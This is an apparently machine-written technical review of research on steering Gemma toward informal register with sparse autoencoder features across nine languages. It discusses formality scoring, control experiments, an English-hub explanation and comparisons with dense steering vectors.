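A strength of 100 therefore moves the residual stream an average of about 49 units along each feature's direction. If the ten directions were unrelated, the similarity would be √(1/10), or about 0.32, and the same strength would move the stream only about 32 units along each.

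### Twenty prompts in nine languages

The 20 prompts were unfinished sentences. Fifteen were neutral, such as "The coffee from that shop tastes", and five were already casual, such as "Dude, the game last night was". The model completed each prompt at six steering strengths, which gave 120 completions per language and 1,080 in total. Native speakers translated the prompts into Hebrew, Russian and German, and GPT-4o translated them into the other five.

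GPT-4o-mini scored each completion from 0 (slang or very casual) to 1 (professional or academic). The researchers then calculated the correlation between strength and formality in each language. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in formality that a straight-line relationship with strength would explain:

| Language | Used to choose features | Correlation | Variance explained (%) |
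|---|---|---:|---:|
| English | yes | −0.506 | 26 |
| Hebrew | yes | −0.398 | 16 |
| Russian | yes | −0.505 | 26 |
| German | no | −0.458 | 21 |
| Japanese | no | −0.508 | 26 |
| Hindi | no | −0.425 | 18 |
| Thai | no | −0.499 | 25 |
| Georgian | no | −0.328 | 11 |
| Amharic | no | −0.437 | 19 |

Steering worked about as well in the six new languages as in the original three, and Japanese had the strongest correlation of the nine. Average formality across the new languages fell from 0.548 at a steering strength of −150 to 0.245 at 100. Most of the drop occurred at positive strengths, so a straight-line fit slightly understates the effect.

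Even so, individual completions vary widely. As a rough estimate, a steady fall of 0.303 over this range of strengths would by itself give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.10. A correlation of −0.45 then implies a total standard deviation of about 0.23. Completions written at the same strength would therefore typically differ from their average by about 0.2, two thirds of the whole effect of steering. Some of this variation comes from the prompts, five of which are already casual, and some comes from errors in the formality scores.

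### Casual or enthusiastic

For the prompt "In my opinion, the movie was", steering at a strength of −150 produced measured, explanatory prose in every language. At a strength of 100, the English completion was "so good", the Hebrew one meant "really fun", and the Russian ones included words for "awesome" and "a blast". Kialy and colleagues point out that the model used expressions natural to each language instead of translating one English phrase.

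The Russian word translated as "a blast" literally means "bomb". It is the most common slang term in the Russian data used to choose the features, accounting for 12.6% of the slang instances, so its appearance in the steered text is not independent evidence that the features represent slang in general. Local slang in the German or Thai completions would be more convincing, because the researchers chose the features without using German or Thai text.

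All of these examples are also praise, and "so good" and "really fun" are not slang. Of the 20 English prompts, 18 lead naturally to evaluating something such as a concert, a car or an outfit, so if v made the model more enthusiastic, the effect could appear in nearly every completion. GPT-4o-mini would probably score "so good" as less formal than a balanced review. At least one of the ten features, 93521, promotes several words of praise, including "awesome" and "coolest".

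Another example is better evidence of a change in register. After "Yo, that party was", steering toward formality produced "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people", while steering toward informality produced "LIT last night!" Both completions are positive, so a shift toward praise can't explain the difference. But the casual one also sounds more excited, with capital letters and an exclamation mark.

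Prompts that don't invite an opinion would help separate casualness from enthusiasm. For example, steering might change "To get to the station, walk two blocks north" into "To get to the station, just head up the road a couple blocks", which is more casual but no more enthusiastic.

### How well GPT-4o-mini judges formality

To check GPT-4o-mini's scores, one fluent speaker of each of four languages rated 30 completions. The correlation between the scores and the human ratings was 0.80 for German, 0.77 for English, 0.47 for Hebrew and 0.37 for Russian. With only 30 completions, the Russian figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.64). Two people rating the same completions agreed at 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew. Nobody checked the scores for Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian or Amharic.

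Random errors in the scores would weaken their correlation with steering strength, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the effect of steering is exaggerated. If the human ratings for German were exactly right and GPT-4o-mini's errors were random, the true correlation would be −0.458 / 0.803, or about −0.57.

Consistent errors are a bigger problem. If GPT-4o-mini tends to rate excited text as informal, steering toward excitement will lower the formality scores. The researchers rescored the 120 human-rated completions with two other versions of the instructions, and correlations between the three sets of scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. This shows that the exact wording matters little, but all three versions could share a bias.

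### Random features as a control

Any large change to the residual stream might make text less formal. To test this, Kialy and colleagues built five steering directions from ten random features each and used them in English and German, at strengths of −150, 0 and 150:

| Language | Features | Formality at −150 | Formality at 150 | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | slang | 0.615 | 0.165 | −0.791 |
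| English | random | 0.434 | 0.435 | 0.006 |
| German | slang | 0.660 | 0.205 | −0.743 |
| German | random | 0.470 | 0.439 | −0.060 |

Random directions hardly changed formality, so the size of the change to the residual stream can't explain the result. (The correlations for the slang features are stronger than in the main experiment partly because this test used only two extreme strengths and zero.)

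The control doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini mistook damaged text for casual text, although Kialy and colleagues argue that it also rules this out. They report that the text was still coherent after random steering, so the control doesn't test how GPT-4o-mini scores incoherent text. With the slang features, perplexity rose sharply at strengths above 100, so some of the completions at 150 may have been damaged.

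The main experiment is less likely to have this problem because it stopped at 100. Up to that point, perplexity was stable when measured with Gemma and with two other models. Perplexity can fail to detect repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict, but short completions are less likely to be repetitive.

Random features are also a weak control for ten related features. Random features are less similar to one another, so steering at the same strength moves the residual stream less along each one, and their effects on the output may cancel out. A stricter control would use features for enthusiasm or youth culture that are as similar to one another as the original ten. If those features lowered formality just as much, the experiment would not show that v represents register.

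A researcher could also remove enthusiasm from the steering direction. If e is a direction of length 1 that represents enthusiasm, the part of v that is unrelated to it is:

v′ = v − (v · e)e

The researcher would then rescale v′ to length 1 and repeat the experiment. If formality still fell by about as much, enthusiasm would probably not explain the drop. If the effect mostly disappeared, the features would be changing the text's enthusiasm more than its formality.

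### Features from layer 9 and from two languages

Kialy and colleagues repeated the experiment in the three original languages with the nine shared features at layer 9. They also tested features from only two languages. To steer English, for example, they used features that were among the 20 highest-scoring in both Hebrew and Russian but not in English. The table gives the correlations between strength and formality:

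| Language steered | Shared by all three, layer 9 | From the other two, layer 9 | Shared by all three, layer 20 | From the other two, layer 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | −0.623 | −0.701 | −0.506 | −0.724 |
| Hebrew | −0.637 | −0.675 | −0.398 | −0.768 |
| Russian | −0.631 | −0.628 | −0.505 | −0.770 |

The features shared by all three languages steer better at layer 9 than at layer 20, even though their directions are less similar at layer 9 (0.065 on average, compared with 0.152 at layer 20). Kialy and colleagues conclude that how closely features cluster and how well they steer are different properties. The comparison may also be uneven, because the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so a strength of 100 is probably a larger relative change at layer 9. Setting the strength as a percentage of the residual stream's length would be fairer.

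At layer 20, the features from two languages steer much better than those shared by all three. For Hebrew, they explain 59% of the variance in formality, compared with 16% for the shared features. If both tests used the same steering strengths, a feature can make text casual without being shared by all three languages or being among the best detectors of slang in the target language. The researchers take this as evidence that information about informal register extends well beyond the shared features.

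Feature 115163 offers another possible explanation. It fires more often on slang than on literal uses in Hebrew and Russian, but not in English. Yet it promotes the English words "stuff", "stupid", "crazy" and "gonna", and it is in the set used to steer English. It could make English text more casual simply by making these words more likely. Arad and colleagues found that the text that activates a feature can be quite different from the text the feature promotes.

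### A shared representation or an English hub

Kialy and colleagues' main interpretation is that Gemma has a partly shared representation of informal register. They suggest this representation may be broader than register, covering how people signal group membership by departing from standard language. If so, the same features should respond to taboo words, group jargon and switching between languages.

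Another possibility is that the features are an "English-anchored hub", meaning that the model may represent casual language mainly in terms of English and convert the result into other languages. This would explain why features that detect only Hebrew or Russian slang promote English words. It would also fit the finding that roughly 10% of completions changed language, nearly always to English and more often at positive steering strengths.

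Research on other models makes an English hub plausible. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Llama 2's middle layers represent text in other languages in a space aligned with English. The paper also reports tests on Llama 3.1 8B, where ablating the features for Portuguese or German made the model worse at predicting that language. Ablating the English features had almost no effect in most layers, possibly because information about English is mixed with general concepts.

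Switching to English could also inflate the effect of steering. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 15% of a language's 120 completions switched to English, all at the two positive strengths, 50 and 100. Those 18 completions would be 45% of the text at those strengths, and the formality scores there would largely reflect casual English. The researchers report only that, for most of the languages, more than 80% of completions stayed in the original language. They don't give the correlations without the English completions.

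The Japanese results are the best evidence against this explanation. Japanese had the strongest correlation even though more than 95% of its completions stayed in Japanese, so the steering must have changed the Japanese text itself. An English hub could still be responsible, since later layers might turn a signal for casual English into casual Japanese.

Testing grammatical markers of formality that have no close English equivalent would help show what the features control. Japanese has polite and plain verb endings, and German has formal and informal words for "you". A direction for informal register should affect these markers as well as make slang more common. The existing Japanese completions may be enough to check verb endings, but the German test would need new prompts that address someone.

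### One direction from two averages

A researcher can also make text more casual without a sparse autoencoder. The usual method is to average the model's activations on casual text, average them on formal text, and subtract:

d = average(casual) − average(formal)

The result is a dense direction, which can involve every number in the residual stream instead of a few chosen features. Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, which average (2, 5, 1) on casual text and (2, 1, 4) on formal text. The difference is (0, 4, −3), which has length 5 and becomes (0, 0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. The first number is zero because its average is the same for both kinds of text. If the two sets of text cover the same topics, most information about topic should cancel in the same way, but anything that consistently differs between them, such as spelling or enthusiasm, will remain.

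The dense direction is closely related to the features. Since a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the residual stream as a sum of feature directions, the difference between the averages is approximately:

d ≈ Σ (average activation of feature i on casual text − its average on formal text) × dᵢ

The dense direction weights every feature by how much its average activation differs between the two kinds of text. Kialy and colleagues' direction uses only ten features, weighted equally. Leaving out the rest may remove features for particular words or languages, but it also discards any information they carry about register.

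*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) uses the same calculation for several styles by subtracting the average for all the other styles from the average for the target style. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to emotional tone, such as joy, and includes a human evaluation. This method could produce the enthusiasm direction needed to test the slang features.

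Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, tested formality in Mistral 7B, a chat model. They gave it prompts with four example answers, either all formal or all informal. They averaged the outputs of its attention heads for each kind of prompt over 30 pairs, then subtracted one average from the other, separately for each step of the answer. Adding this difference made answers more formal or more informal, depending on which average they had subtracted. Subtracting the difference for formality made answers less formal than usual.

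Steering formality was costly, since even weak steering raised perplexity considerably. Scalena and colleagues suspected that the steering continued after the text had already taken on the desired style. They therefore set the strength separately at each step:

strength = min(KL(p ‖ q), 2)

Here p and q are the probabilities of the most likely next tokens without steering and with strong steering, respectively. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p × log(p/q) over those tokens, and it measures how much the steering changes the probabilities. For example, if "good" and "lit" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without steering and 0.5 each with strong steering, the strength is about 0.37. The strength is 0 if steering would change nothing.

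Varying the steering strength from token to token generally gave the best balance between style and fluency when informality was combined with a change of language. In an example that combined language with unsafe content, the strength fell sharply after the first few tokens. Kialy and colleagues instead applied the same strength at every token, so reducing it after the first few tokens might let them steer more strongly before the text breaks down.

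Dense directions can also work in languages other than those used to calculate them. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, calculated directions for formality and six other properties from English text alone. They then combined each one with a direction for one of nine target languages, in nine models including Gemma 2 9B. With fixed strengths, the average score was 49.6 out of 100, ranging from 70.6 for English to 26.5 for Arabic. When the researchers trained the model to adjust both strengths according to context, the average rose to 82.5, compared with 72.4 for prompting. These scores cover all seven properties and also measure relevance and the choice of language, so they don't show how well formality alone transferred.

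If a direction from English text can work in other languages, the Gemma experiment could steer Japanese or Thai text successfully without features that detect slang in several languages. Either a shared representation or an English hub would allow this.

Average differences work better for some properties than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that they are more reliable when the differences between individual examples point the same way and when the two groups are well separated along the resulting direction. Informal writing may be a difficult case because one pair of sentences might differ in slang, another in missing capitals and another in contractions. If the model represents these changes in different directions, the average may capture none of them well.

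### Sparse features against simple baselines

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, reported that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Prompting did better on average than every steering method except ReFT-r1, which trains its steering direction. With every steering method, the model became worse at following instructions as the steering strength increased.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark, which relied on automatic labels from Neuronpedia, used badly chosen features. They instead looked for features whose firing predicted the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. They tested these features on the same Gemma model that Kialy and colleagues used.

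The benchmark scores each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction, and including the chosen concept, then takes the harmonic mean, so a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. For several groups of tags, the chosen features scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. They still scored below prompting. Random features with Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in the original benchmark, so better selection and labelling probably account for most of the improvement.

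Wong and colleagues compared sparse features with dense directions for controlling the language of a translation. They chose features that fired on every sample of the target language, then removed those that also fired on every random string of tokens. This usually left fewer than five features per language. The table gives the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, a measure of translation quality:

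| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected sparse features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 | 21.8 |
| Average difference in the residual stream | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 20.5 |
| Average difference in sparse features | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| Prompting | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 30.8 |

The selected features beat the dense direction by only 1.3 points on average. Features used without this selection did worse than the dense direction, mainly because they failed on Llama. Any advantage of sparse features therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose them. Prompting did best on this task but worst on a second one, where the models had to read a passage in English and answer in another language. It scored 10.8 on the second task, compared with 19.4 for the selected features and 18.9 for the dense direction.

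Sparse features may be more useful when styles are easy to confuse. In *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) steered a small model between different kinds of feedback on students' code, such as explaining a program and evaluating it. Steering with dense activations often mixed the two kinds, and they report that a sparse representation made the target style easier to isolate. Sparse features might also help separate casual writing from enthusiasm.

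None of these comparisons isolates formality, and Kialy and colleagues don't compare their ten features with a dense direction. They could compute one from their existing data by subtracting the average residual stream at literal uses from the average at slang uses. Steering the same prompts separately with the features and with the dense direction, at strengths that leave the text equally fluent, would show which changes formality more. Rating the completions for enthusiasm as well would show whether the features change register with less effect on enthusiasm.
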